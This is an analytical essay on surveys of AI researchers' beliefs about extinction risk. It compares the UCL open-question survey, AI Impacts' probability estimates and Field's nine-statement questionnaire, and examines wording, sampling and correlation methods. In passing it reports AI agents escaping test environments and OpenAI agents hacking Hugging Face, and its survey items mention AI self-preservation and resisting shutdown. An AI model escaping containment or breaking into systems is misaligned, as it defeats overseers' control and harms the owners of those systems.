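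Several results support this conclusion. Researchers could have written anything, and most wrote about people: criminals who use AI to do harm, companies that profit from it, employers that replace workers and users who trust it too much. Even among the 51% of respondents who agreed that AGI is inevitable, only about one in twenty named existential risk, so disbelief in advanced AI doesn't explain why so few did. According to Karanam, the share was also about the same in companies as in universities. Even on the loosest reading of the codes, at least 88% of the answers were about something other than existential risk. A journalist who had followed the debate about extinction in 2023 and 2024 would probably have expected far more answers about it.

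The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), the first report on the survey, found that researchers and the public also shared concerns about disinformation, the use of personal data and cybercrime. Two thirds of the researchers agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for their effects, and many used their written answers to criticise hype, opaque models and the concentration of power in a few companies.

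An open question is a reasonable way to find this out. *Can we trust measures of trust?* explains that such questions reveal what people think of spontaneously, without a list of options to steer them. Geer (1991) tested the method in an experiment in *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?* and found that, on balance, people's answers reflected the concerns important to them.

The conclusion goes further than the answers support. Narayanan and Kapoor call AI normal as a description of current AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat it. The survey shows that in the summer of 2024 most respondents' worries fitted the description. It offers less support for the prediction, since half of the respondents expected AGI, which the questionnaire left undefined. O'Donovan and his co-authors recommend that policymakers and researchers work on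 risks already of clear concern, "rather than speculating on future potential risks". That would follow only if the most common worries were also the ones most in need of attention. A danger that few people think about can still deserve work, especially if preparing for it takes years.

The paper also argues that its results support the idea that "distance lends enchantment", meaning that the people closest to AI are less certain about it than those further away. But few respondents can have been close to the most advanced systems, which a handful of companies build. "Industry" includes many firms that only apply AI, so the similarity between industry and university respondents is weak evidence about the staff of OpenAI or Anthropic.

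Researchers might well answer the same question differently today. The fieldwork ended a few months before the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in many steps before they answer, and two years before AI agents escaped from test environments.

### What a top worry measures

An answer about "one thing" leaves out nearly everything else the respondent thinks. In the same questionnaire, researchers also chose their concerns from a list, and 77% picked misinformation and fake news (Tech Brew, 2025), but only 8.8% raised misinformation in the open question. Similarly, 65% picked the use of personal data without consent, while 4.0% raised privacy in the open question. The 4.0% is not evidence that the other 96% don't care about privacy, and the 3.4% for existential risk is no better evidence that nearly all researchers dismiss it. There is also no standard way to convert one kind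 of figure into the other, since the list figure was about nine times the open-answer figure for misinformation and about sixteen times for privacy.

The rest of the wording matters too. In September 2009, Yeager, Larson and colleagues randomly gave about 900 Americans one of four versions of an open question about the most important problem (*Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities*, 2011).

| Version | The economy or unemployment | Global warming or the environment |
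|---|---|---|
| Most important problem facing the country today | 49% | 1% |
| Most important problem facing the world today | 32% | 7% |
| Most important problem facing the world in the future | 21% | 14% |
| Most serious problem facing the world in the future if nobody acts to stop it | 10% | 25% |

Almost nobody names the environment in response to the first version, but it is the most common answer to the last. In a larger experiment with twelve versions, the team found that replacing "important" with "serious" made no difference, but each of the other changes did.

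The UCL question asks what worries people about AI without specifying a time, so some people will have answered about the present and others about the next fifty years. If the team had asked for the most serious harm AI could do in the future if nobody acted to prevent it, existential risk would probably have come up more often. It's hard to guess how much more often, since the American question was about every problem in the world and the UCL question was only about AI. Yeager and his co-authors don't regard the traditional version as flawed, and the UCL version isn't flawed either, but it measures something different from a question about future harm.

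People can also name a new top worry without having become more worried about it. In *On the Salience of Political Issues*, Wlezien (2003) argues that people name the issue that ranks highest when you combine how much they care about it with how far things are from what they want. Suppose a researcher scores extinction 10 for importance and 3 for how bad the situation is, and misinformation 5 and 7. Multiplying the scores gives 30 for extinction and 35 for misinformation, so the researcher names misinformation. If better detection tools reduced the 7 to a 5, misinformation would fall to 25 and the researcher would name extinction, even though its score was still 30. A second UCL survey could therefore find twice as many people naming existential risk simply because another problem had become less pressing.

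People can also think something is likely without worrying about it much. Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, reviewed more than 50 studies of how people thought about nuclear war. In a Pittsburgh survey, people on average put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetimes at about a third, and most Americans rated their own chances of surviving one as poor. Yet the typical adult seldom worried about it. An AI researcher could likewise put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and still write "jobs" in the box, because jobs are what comes to mind at work. So the UCL result doesn't contradict the surveys in "Surveys that ask for probabilities and ratings", which ask how likely extinction is.

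Even specialists in AI risk can rank risks differently by concern and by severity. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to rate the severity of 24 risks and pick the three that concerned them most (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Attacks with AI-powered weapons or computers ranked near the top on both measures, but overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth by concern and only twentieth by severity. Part of the difference may come from who answered, because the experts rated severity only for risks within their expertise but chose their top concerns from the whole list.

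A count of top worries is good evidence of what occupies people's minds, and this one suggests that AI researchers in general were not preoccupied with extinction in 2024. To estimate how many rejected the idea that AI could cause extinction, a team would have to count the people who said so. The published examples include one such researcher, who wrote about harmful uses of AI and added, "I am not worried about super intelligent gone-rogue AI itself". About 52 people, 1.4% of respondents, said that nothing about AI worried them. Most of the others could hold any view on existential risk.

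The answers also give little evidence of why researchers disagree. "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction" names an outcome but gives no reason for expecting it, so a coder can't tell whether the writer accepts the alignment argument, the argument about instrumental incentives, or neither. A follow-up question, "Why does that worry you more than anything else?", would have helped with the 126 people who named existential risk. The team would have needed to ask the other respondents directly what they thought of existential risk.

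## Surveys that ask for probabilities and ratings

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has asked AI researchers how likely AI is to cause human extinction or something about as bad. In its October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, the median answer was 5% on most versions of the question and 10% on one. Less than a year later, the UCL team found that only 3% of its respondents named existential risk as what worried them most. The two teams disagree about method, but both figures can be right, because a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about something else.

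AI Impacts ran its Expert Survey on Progress in AI in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In October 2025 it said that the 2024 results were coming soon, but they don't appear to have come out since. The latest figures are therefore from the 2023 survey, eleven months after the release of ChatGPT.

For the 2023 round of their survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues tried to reach everyone who had published in the previous year at five large AI conferences or in one leading journal. They wrote to roughly 20,000 people, and 15% of those they managed to contact took part. The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. The researchers offered each person about $50 and sent many reminders.

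### How the wording changes the answer

AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents different versions of many questions. The groups should hold much the same opinions, so a large gap between their answers must come from the wording, which psychologists call a framing effect. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) lists the questions, four of which concern extinction or a similar outcome.

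| What people had to estimate | Who got the question | Median |
|---|---|---|
| The chance that AI advances cause human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | About half | 5% |
| The chance that human inability to control advanced AI causes that outcome | About a quarter | 10% |
| The chance that AI advances cause that outcome within 100 years | About a quarter | 5% |
| The chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, once AI can do every task better than people | Nearly everyone | 5% |

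The 10% is odd because extinction from losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI of any kind, which includes it. People often find an outcome more believable when they hear a cause for it, and that may have happened here.

The gap between medians of 5% and 10% is also smaller than it looks. People tend to answer in round numbers, so few choose anything between 5% and 10%, and a small shift in opinion can double the median. Grace and colleagues report that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, depending on the question. A median of 10% requires at least half of the answers to be that high, so the 51% must be for the question about control. If 2% of the people asked that question had answered 5% instead of 10%, its median would probably have been 5% too. The share who gave at least 10% is therefore a better summary than the median.

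Wording made a much bigger difference to dates. The team asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half of the people who got this question said in how many years the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance that it would happen within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The 50% mark was 17 years away in the first group and 34 in the second.

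For example, someone might give chances of 20%, 40% and 70% for the three periods. A straight line between the last two answers puts the 50% mark 30 years away. If the team had instead asked the same person when the chance would reach 50%, the answer might well have been 15 years. The respondent wouldn't notice the conflict, because each person saw only one form of the question.

To combine the answers, the team fitted a smooth curve to each person's three numbers and averaged the curves. The average curve reaches 50% in 2047. The team asked a separate group about occupations instead of tasks, and that group's curve reaches 50% in 2116, 69 years later. Jobs consist of tasks, so a machine that could do every task should be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues don't know what explains the gap, but they point out other differences between the questions. Only the people asked about tasks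 had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those asked about occupations first gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then had to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking of that job probably led them to give later dates.

In the summer of 2022, the same question about tasks had given a date of 2060. The 13-year drop by October 2023 is good evidence that opinion changed, because the wording was the same and the researchers from the four added venues held similar views to the others. But switching between the two forms of the question moves the date by 17 years, more than opinion moved over a period that included the release of ChatGPT. Comparing surveys with different wording could easily show a trend that doesn't exist.

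Answers about extinction have been much steadier than answers about when advanced AI will arrive. The median chance given to an extremely bad outcome was 5% in both 2016 and 2023. Researchers may have a stable view of the danger that doesn't depend on when advanced AI arrives. Many may also write 5% for anything they consider unlikely but can't rule out.

### How 3% and 5% can both be true

Here is an invented population of 100 researchers who have answered both teams' questions.

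| Researchers | Chance that AI causes extinction | What worries them most |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | 1% | Hype, bias or jobs |
| 25 | 5% | Misinformation or jobs |
| 37 | 20% | Malicious use or misinformation |
| 3 | 50% | Existential risk |

The median of the 100 answers is 5%, because the 50th and 51st are both 5% when sorted. Forty people give at least 10%, a share within the range that AI Impacts found. But only three write "existential risk" when asked for their main worry.

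The 37 people in the third row think there is a one-in-five chance that AI will kill everyone, but they name something else as their biggest worry. If all 37 named existential risk instead, 40% of the population would name it, and the median probability estimate would still be 5%. So a reader can't tell from the median how many researchers are preoccupied with extinction.

The two teams got closer results when their questions were more alike. AI Impacts also asked people to rate how much concern various scenarios deserve, and 86% thought the spread of false information, for example through deepfakes, deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern. That is close to the 77% who picked misinformation from UCL's list.

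### Are the questions themselves misleading?

The UCL team objects to treating researchers as experts who can predict the future. It argues that asking them for probabilities reveals little about how varied or uncertain their views are, and excludes other ways of thinking about risk. It prefers surveys that ask scientists about their own field. In one such survey, of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Karanam likewise values the researchers' answers for what they revealed about perceptions of risk, not for their "predictive power".

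The results are hard to reconcile with the complaint about variety and uncertainty. Grace and colleagues found that 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from AI able to do every task were more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes, and 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good ones. Many researchers evidently take both possibilities seriously. Bao and colleagues found a similar pattern when they grouped 2,352 scientists by how much risk and benefit they saw in AI: 40.9% saw both as high. A single scale from worried to hopeful would put those people in the middle, along with people who expect AI to make little difference.

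The complaint about other ways of thinking is stronger. A researcher who fears that a few companies will become too powerful can't express that fear by giving a probability of extinction. Ratings of other scenarios help, but respondents rated scenarios that AI Impacts had chosen, while the UCL respondents could write whatever they liked.

The two teams disagree less about prediction than their exchange suggests. In the AI Impacts FAQ, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, calls the forecasts rough estimates and sees little reason to think they are highly reliable. She gives two reasons to collect them anyway. First, the answers disprove the common claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. Second, governments have to guess about the future whenever they decide how strictly to regulate a technology, so they may as well hear the guesses of people who know it well. The first reason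 is better because it requires only an accurate record of what researchers believe, while the second also requires their guesses to have some predictive value.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports two objections from computer scientists. One, from Thomas Dietterich, is that some questions assume AI with human-level abilities will be built. The question in the last row of the first table does ask people to suppose that such AI exists. Someone who thinks there is a 60% chance it will ever exist, and a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if it does, would answer 10% to that question, although their overall estimate is 6%. But the other three questions don't assume this, and their medians were at least as high, so the assumption can't have produced the 5%.

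Tim van Erven, a survey participant, objected that the survey encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying how extinction would happen. A more specific question would be easier to interpret, but it wouldn't necessarily produce lower estimates. The only one of the four versions that named a cause, the loss of human control, had the highest median.

People may also write 5% when they mean something far smaller, because they rarely have to express a chance like one in a million. Grace gives 0.01% and 0.000001% as examples of what such a respondent might have in mind. AI Impacts could test this by asking a random half of the respondents for a percentage and the other half for odds of "1 in" some number. Even if many of the 5% answers meant "almost zero", that reading would be less plausible for the 38% to 51% of respondents who gave at least 10%.

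### The people who did not answer

Like UCL, AI Impacts did not hear from most of the people it invited. It compares its response rate of 15% with 4%, the lowest of UCL's figures. This overstates the difference, because the 15% includes people who stopped early. If both teams counted everyone who reached the end, and only those people, the rates would be about 14% for AI Impacts and 5.3% for UCL.

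AI Impacts has still done more to address non-response bias. Its invitation was vague, so people had little reason to accept or decline because of their views on extinction, and the payment gave people with no interest in the subject a reason to take part. Only about 15% of those who opened the survey and looked at the questions left without answering any, and 95% of those who answered at least one reached the end. Few people can therefore have quit out of annoyance at the questions about extinction.

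For its 2023 survey, AI Impacts also looked up details of people who had not responded. Women took part at about two thirds of the overall rate and generally expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they were only about a tenth of the people invited. People who had done their first degree in Asia took part slightly less often than average and gave higher estimates of the risk, so their lower response rate made the survey's overall estimate slightly too low. These checks are useful, but AI Impacts could not look up the opinions of people who had not responded, and gender and education are poor substitutes.

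A strong bias in who takes part would change the results without overturning them. If researchers who put the chance of something as bad as extinction at 10% or more were twice as likely to take part as everyone else, their true share of the field would be 23% to 34%, instead of 38% to 51%. If they were half as likely to take part, it would be 55% to 68%.

Some researchers also refuse on principle to answer surveys like this. Grace mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that perhaps a tenth of non-respondents, or 8.5% of everyone invited, stayed away for reasons connected with their opinions, though Grace doubts the share is that high. If all of them would have answered 0%, and the other non-respondents resembled the people who took part, the true median would be at about the 45th percentile of the answers AI Impacts collected, instead of the 50th. On the questions about extinction or disempowerment,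 the answer at that point is still 5%.

Grace's best reply concerns respondents who had hardly considered the subject. The survey asked respondents how much they had thought about the social effects of machines smarter than people. Among those who chose "very little" or "a little", which meant at most that it had come up in conversation a few times, the median estimate for the chance of extinction or disempowerment was also 5%. These people are unlikely to have spent 15 minutes on the survey because they were worried about extinction. Only 10.3% of respondents called the subject a particular interest, and nearly all AI safety researchers would be in that group.

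This is convincing evidence that the 5% did not come from people already strongly worried about AI risk, and it is AI Impacts' best defense against the charge of bias. But it also makes the 5% less useful as a forecast, because someone who can't remember ever thinking about a question has no worked-out reasons for the answer. That supports the UCL team's doubts about treating these researchers as forecasters. Gates had found a similar lack of familiarity in early 2022 among authors from two of the six venues, only 41% of whom had heard of AI alignment.

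### What other groups answer

In February 2026, 59 people at a summit on existential risk gave a median estimate of 25%, five times the usual figure from AI Impacts. Opinions may have changed in the more than two years between the AI Impacts survey and the summit, but the main reason for the gap is probably the choice of people, since those who attend such a summit usually think the risk is serious enough to work on. One commenter complained that the organisers had invited people partly for sharing a set of ideas, told them to read memos by some of the most prominent supporters of those ideas, and then polled them. The commenter guessed that this group represented about 30% of the thinking on existential risk and AI safety.

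The 25% is still useful as a record of what that group believes, if nobody presents it as the view of AI researchers in general. A group this small also has little influence on a broad survey. If all 59 had joined the AI Impacts sample and given very high answers, the median would have moved only from the 50th to the 51st percentile of the original answers.

A survey can include specialists from many sectors and still not represent AI researchers as a whole. The University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) reports on a survey of 272 people by Saeri and colleagues in late 2025, and describes them as AI risk experts from industry, academia, government and the community. The respondents judged AI a severe threat to national security, finance and information technology. Experts on AI risk have usually thought much harder about the question than typical conference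 authors, but they are also more likely to have entered the field out of worry. According to MIT Sloan, the respondents assessed each risk under two scenarios, so anyone who quotes a rating needs to say which scenario it belongs to.

### More than half for slowing down

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 7 November 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI (the most advanced systems). Two older surveys also covered the speed of development, and the three results appear to show a steady change of opinion.

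| Survey | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, October 2023 | Which rate of AI progress over the next five years would make you most optimistic about humanity's future? | Slower 35%, current speed 27%, faster 38% |
| UCL, June and July 2024 | Should AI be developed as fast as possible? | About 40% against, 29% in favour |
| Survey in Sandle's report, November 2026 | Slow or stop frontier development? | More than half in favour |

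The 2023 figures come from AI Impacts and the 2024 ones from Tech Brew. The questions differ too much to show a trend. Someone can oppose developing AI "as fast as possible" and still be happy with the present speed, so the 40% is not the share who wanted a slowdown in 2024. A researcher can want OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down while hoping for faster progress in medical AI. That person would count towards the majority in 2026 but might have chosen "faster" in 2023.

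A different sample could also produce the whole rise. If 35% of the field still wanted slower progress, as in 2023, but those people were twice as likely as the rest to answer a survey, 52% of the answers would favour slowing down. A sample with more academics might also be more willing to restrict development, since academics in the UCL survey were stricter than people in the AI industry about what data companies may use to train their models.

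A headline share of "more than half" can't by itself show that researchers have changed their minds. Readers would also need to know whom the organisers invited, how many answered, exactly how the questions were worded and who paid for the survey. A university's poll of conference authors would be fairly strong evidence of a shift, while a poll that a campaign group circulated among its supporters would be almost none.

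There are other reasons to think some opinions did shift. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, a Reuters report from September 2026, reports that public alarm grew after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly agreed. Once the heads of two leading companies say this in public, a researcher risks much less by agreeing.

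The same report covers video testimonials that Palisade Research, an AI safety nonprofit, collected from current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In one, Neel Nanda of DeepMind puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% or more and calls that "ridiculously high". The videos show that some people close to the most advanced systems are worried, but they can't show how common the worry is, because Palisade was looking for worried people. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, at least 38% of the researchers who responded had already given a chance of 10% or more to an outcome as bad as extinction.

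The clearest test would be for AI Impacts to ask authors from the same six venues its 2023 question about speed again. New wording could not then explain a change from the 35%, but a difference in who chose to answer still could. That could be a bigger problem than in 2023, when Katja Grace thought few people would decide whether to take part because they recognised the organisers. Grace (2026) has since argued publicly, in *Live disagreements with people around me*, that stopping dangerous AI soon matters far more than avoiding too much regulation. Researchers who have read that post may be more likely to accept the next invitation if they agree with it and less likely if they don't.

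## A questionnaire built from interview objections

The 2022 interviews showed which objections researchers raise, but not how those objections relate to each other in people's thinking. To try to find out, Severin Field turned the objections into a questionnaire during a fellowship at ERA, an AI safety programme in Cambridge. In January 2025 he posted the results from 111 people, who had rated nine statements about AI. He concluded that experts hold one of two world views, "AI as controllable tool" or "AI as uncontrollable agent", and that the least worried people know the least about AI safety. One of the texts that Field gave people to read, by Leopold Aschenbrenner, came out in June 2024, so the answers date from after that.

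### From 42 transcripts to nine statements

Field used the language model Claude to extract the main objections and counterarguments from 42 of Gates's 97 interviews. He then rewrote the top nine as statements, which people rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). He doesn't say in the paper how he chose the 42 interviews, what he asked Claude to look for, or how he picked the top nine.

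Each step lost information. A list of objections doesn't show which ones people later withdrew. Cutting the list to nine statements left out all the common objections to the alignment argument that Gates's team had listed, such as that testing will catch failures. Two of the nine are closer to conclusions than to reasons, namely that catastrophic risks are "generally overstated" and that technical researchers should be concerned about them. Another, that some AIs may be moral patients (beings whose welfare matters for its own sake), is not an objection to AI risk.

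The rewording also changed what people could express. Someone who thinks an off switch would usually work has to disagree that "we can always just turn off our AIs". The statement "Safety work often slows important progress and wastes time" combines two claims, and a respondent may accept only the first.

A second coder could have caught much of this in a few days. They would read ten transcripts without seeing Claude's list, write their own, and compare the two. They would then go through all 42 transcripts and mark who had made each of the nine statements, which would show whether these were the most common objections. If Claude had supplied a quotation for every objection, the coder could also have checked that the summary didn't misrepresent anyone's view. ("Language models that extract arguments from podcast interviews" covers how accurate such models are.) Field, Douglas and Krueger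 (2026) documented this step better in a later study, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They gave Claude one transcript at a time, allowed it to answer "unsure" and published an example of their instructions.

### Seven safety researchers

Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, and about 10% responded. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from his own fellowship programme. The consent form described the survey as a test of familiarity with "AI and AI safety concepts", so people could decide whether to take part based on their interest in safety. Gates and AI Impacts had kept safety out of their invitations.

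Field labels his groups as 73 academics, 18 people in industry, 10 safety researchers and 9 others, but his percentages don't fit those numbers. For example, he reports that 25% of the safety researchers gave a certain answer, which is impossible in a group of ten. The percentages fit groups of 57, 14, 8 and 7, or 86 people in total. The safety researchers' ratings of the nine statements must come from only seven people, because every average for that group is a whole number of sevenths.

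| Statement | Share who agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs may be moral patients | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
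| We can always just turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Academics and people in industry differ by less than half a point on every statement, and with 14 people in the industry group, chance could easily produce differences that small. Safety researchers differ more from the other two groups, but not on every statement. They were only slightly more likely than academics to expect self-preservation drives, although Field treats that belief as a mark of the "agent" view. They differ much more from academics about whether people could switch a system off.

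Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists. The ratings of how far away AGI is and whether existing methods can produce it have probably become the most outdated since 2024.

### Two camps or one long line

Field bases the two world views on correlations between beliefs. People who agreed that AIs will be mere tools also tended to agree that the risks are overstated and that an off switch will work. People who expected AIs to have self-preservation drives tended to think that researchers should be concerned. He drew a network with a line between any two beliefs whose correlation was at least 0.25, and the beliefs formed two clusters. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) later cited the result as evidence of two polarised camps among experts.

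But these correlations show which statements go together, not whether the respondents form separate camps. Suppose everyone sits somewhere on a single line from calm to worried, with most people near the middle. Suppose also that place on the line explains 30% of the variation in answers to each statement, and that the rest is unrelated from one statement to another. Any two statements would then correlate at about 0.3, or −0.3 if one is reassuring and the other alarming. The network would look much like Field's, even though the population contains no camps. Field also reports that people who want AGI soon gave the off-switch statement an average rating of 3.4, compared with 1.8 among those who never want AGI. People at opposite ends of a single line would differ in the same way, and only about six people chose "never".

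The links are also fairly weak. Field reports exact correlations between statements for only two of the nine, and the highest is 0.33. At that level, someone who is above the median on one statement will be above the median on the other about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Many people also held beliefs from both clusters. Since 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, at least 20% must have agreed with both. These views are compatible, since a researcher may think that newspapers exaggerate the danger and that engineers should still take it seriously.

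The wording may have helped to create the clusters. Some people tend to agree with any statement in a questionnaire. All three "tool" statements are reassuring and both of the main "agent" statements are worrying, so this habit would strengthen the correlations within each cluster and weaken the negative correlation between them. A single range of opinion, from reassured to worried, would then look more like two separate sets of beliefs.

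None of the questionnaire's nine statements covered misuse or inequality, so participants who worried mainly about these could not express it in their ratings. In a free-text box, one participant named "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways" as the most pressing risk. Another thought the real danger was slow damage to society from fake news, inequality and autonomous weapons. Both comments describe serious risks without treating AI as an uncontrollable agent. No analysis of the ratings could have identified a group with these concerns.

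### Does ignorance explain the lack of concern?

Field also asked people how well they knew certain terms. In the paper's table, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard of it, so the other 37% knew at least a little about it. The term is the technical name for the idea behind the argument about instrumental incentives. The abstract contradicts the table by saying that only 21% had heard of the term, which is actually the share who knew it well or fairly well. Terms from outside AI safety could be unfamiliar too, since 41% had at most heard of Markov random fields, a statistical tool used in machine learning.

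People can also know an idea without knowing its name. About half of Field's respondents expected self-preservation drives to emerge. In the 2022 interviews, 30 of the 55 people who called the alignment argument valid had never heard of AI alignment.

The link between knowledge and opinion depends on which statement represents concern. These are the correlations for three of the statements. (Scalable oversight means methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than people.)

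| How well people knew | Risks are overstated | We can turn it off | Researchers should be concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| The alignment problem | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.06 |
| Scalable oversight | −0.21 | −0.25 | 0.06 |
| Instrumental convergence | −0.23 | −0.30 | 0.09 |

Knowledge was almost uncorrelated with whether people thought researchers should be concerned. It was more closely related to whether they thought the risks were overstated, but that correlation was −0.23, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. Field calls the link strong in his conclusion. His chart also marks correlations of about −0.1 as statistically significant, which can't be right. The p-values elsewhere in the paper fit a sample of about 80, and with 80 people a correlation has to be at least about 0.22 in either direction to be statistically significant.

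Field suggests that some of the scepticism comes from not knowing the research, but a correlation can't establish this. In his data, people who knew Markov random fields well were more likely to say that AGI is too far away to worry about (correlation 0.28). By the same reasoning, a sceptic could claim that worry comes from not knowing machine learning.

Concern may instead lead people to read. Someone who already fears AI has a reason to look up the arguments, and learns the vocabulary in the process. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median audience member at a Harvard event put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at 40% to 60% before it began. Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts in 2023 had given 5% in answer to a similar question. The audience may have learned something at the event, but most of them were already worried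 when they arrived.

Field's choice of sample could also have produced much of the link. The seven safety researchers averaged 1.57 on whether the risks are overstated, and everyone else averaged about 3.3. If the seven averaged between 3 and 3.5 on the 0-to-4 scale for knowing instrumental convergence, the correlation for the whole sample would be roughly −0.15 to −0.20 even if knowledge and opinion were unrelated among everyone else. That is most of the −0.23 that Field reports.

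The same seven safety researchers also affect Field's most striking comparison. Only 15% of those who knew scalable oversight well agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. If about 20 people knew it well, the 15% is three people. None of the seven can have agreed, because their average is too low for any of them to have answered 4. If all seven were among the 20, leaving them out would raise the 15% to 23%. Field could quickly settle how much they affect his results by recalculating everything without them.

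Other data suggest that a weak link would remain. *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment* (Gates, 2022) found that interviewees who had heard of AI safety or alignment were "weakly but fairly robustly" more likely to accept the arguments. Only three of those interviewees were known to work on alignment already, so safety researchers can't explain much of that result. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* found that researchers in AI Impacts' 2022 survey who had thought more about advanced AI were also more concerned about existential risk. Both results could arise because learning about the topic creates concern or because concern leads people to learn about it.

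### What the reading passages changed

An experiment can separate those two ideas, and Field ran a small one. He randomly assigned each participant one of four short texts. In the first, Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, explained the alignment problem. In the second, Bill Joy warned mainly about technologies other than AI, and in the third, Aschenbrenner described a dramatic near future. The fourth, a WIRED article about preventing malicious uses of AI, mentioned neither AGI nor extinction and served as the baseline. Participants rated the nine statements before and after reading.

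Concern rose slightly, but no text had a statistically significant effect. Participants found Russell's text the most convincing. The paper doesn't report how many people read each text. Since 87 people got past this part of the survey, an even split would be about 22 per text.

Comparisons between groups that small would miss most realistic effects. Suppose the changes in people's ratings have a standard deviation of 0.75 points, and one text shifts its readers' ratings 0.3 points further than the baseline does. A comparison of 22 people with 22 others would miss that difference about three times in four. Field would have needed about 100 people in each group to detect it four times in five.

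Field takes the small changes as a sign that people hold firm world views and may be defensive about them. This is hard to reconcile with his suggestion that sceptics simply don't know the research, because then an explanation from Russell ought to have helped. The two ideas could both be true if five minutes of reading is too little to make anyone familiar with a field. But some participants gave reasons for rejecting what they read. One complained of naive extrapolation from a graph, saying that by the same logic Moore's law would eventually produce impossibly small transistors. More reading might not change that person's mind, because they object to the argument itself.

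### Methods that could find the camps

Factor analysis would be a better test of whether the beliefs form one line or two clusters. It looks for a small number of hidden dimensions that could explain why answers to different statements rise and fall together. A new survey could write five or six statements for each suspected dimension, half reassuring and half worrying, and put them to several hundred researchers. The team would identify the dimensions in one half of the sample and check them in the other. If one dimension explained the answers about as well as two, there would be little reason to speak of separate world views.

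Factor analysis in this form still groups statements, while latent class analysis groups people with similar patterns of answers. *Normative boundaries of AI in scientific work* (2026) applied it to PhD researchers' comfort with using AI for five research tasks. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) found four classes in the American public, which could not all be ranked on a single scale. The most alarmed class distrusted AI the most, but a less worried class was more sceptical of AI driving. The method can also split a continuous range of opinion into classes that don't really exist, so a team should check that classes describe the answers better than a continuous scale does.

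Q methodology goes further by making participants weigh the statements against each other. The team collects many statements and cuts them to a few dozen, and each participant sorts these by agreement or importance. The team then correlates people instead of statements and groups those with similar rankings. Here is an invented example with five statements, scored from 2 (agree most) to −2 (agree least).

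| Statement | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| We can always switch it off | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Testing will catch the problems | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Companies will misuse it | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| AGI is far away | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| Systems will resist shutdown | −2 | −1 | −2 |

Ana's and Ben's answers correlate at 0.8, so they belong in the same group. Chloe's correlate at 0.1 with Ana's and −0.1 with Ben's. She doesn't expect systems to resist, but she doubts that anyone would switch them off, perhaps because companies would lose money. She holds a third view, but Field's nine statements would probably have put her between his two camps.

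The choice of statements matters as much here as it did for Field, but teams using this method usually start with far more. The Osaka University report *ELSI NOTE 67* describes a pilot from December 2023 that began with about 200 statements, some from focus groups. The researchers cut these to 39, asked a panel of patients and members of the public to comment, and revised the wording. A study of AI risk could collect statements from the 83 public transcripts from 2022, narrow and revise them in the same way, and ask both worried and unworried researchers whether the final list lets them express what they think.

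The samples can be small. *Understanding Researchers' AI Readiness in a Higher Education Context* used the method with 43 graduate students and faculty in Qatar and found five main viewpoints, one of which had two opposing versions. This shows that a sample half the size of Field's can reveal more than two viewpoints, but the study covered a different subject, so it isn't evidence that AI researchers hold five views on existential risk.

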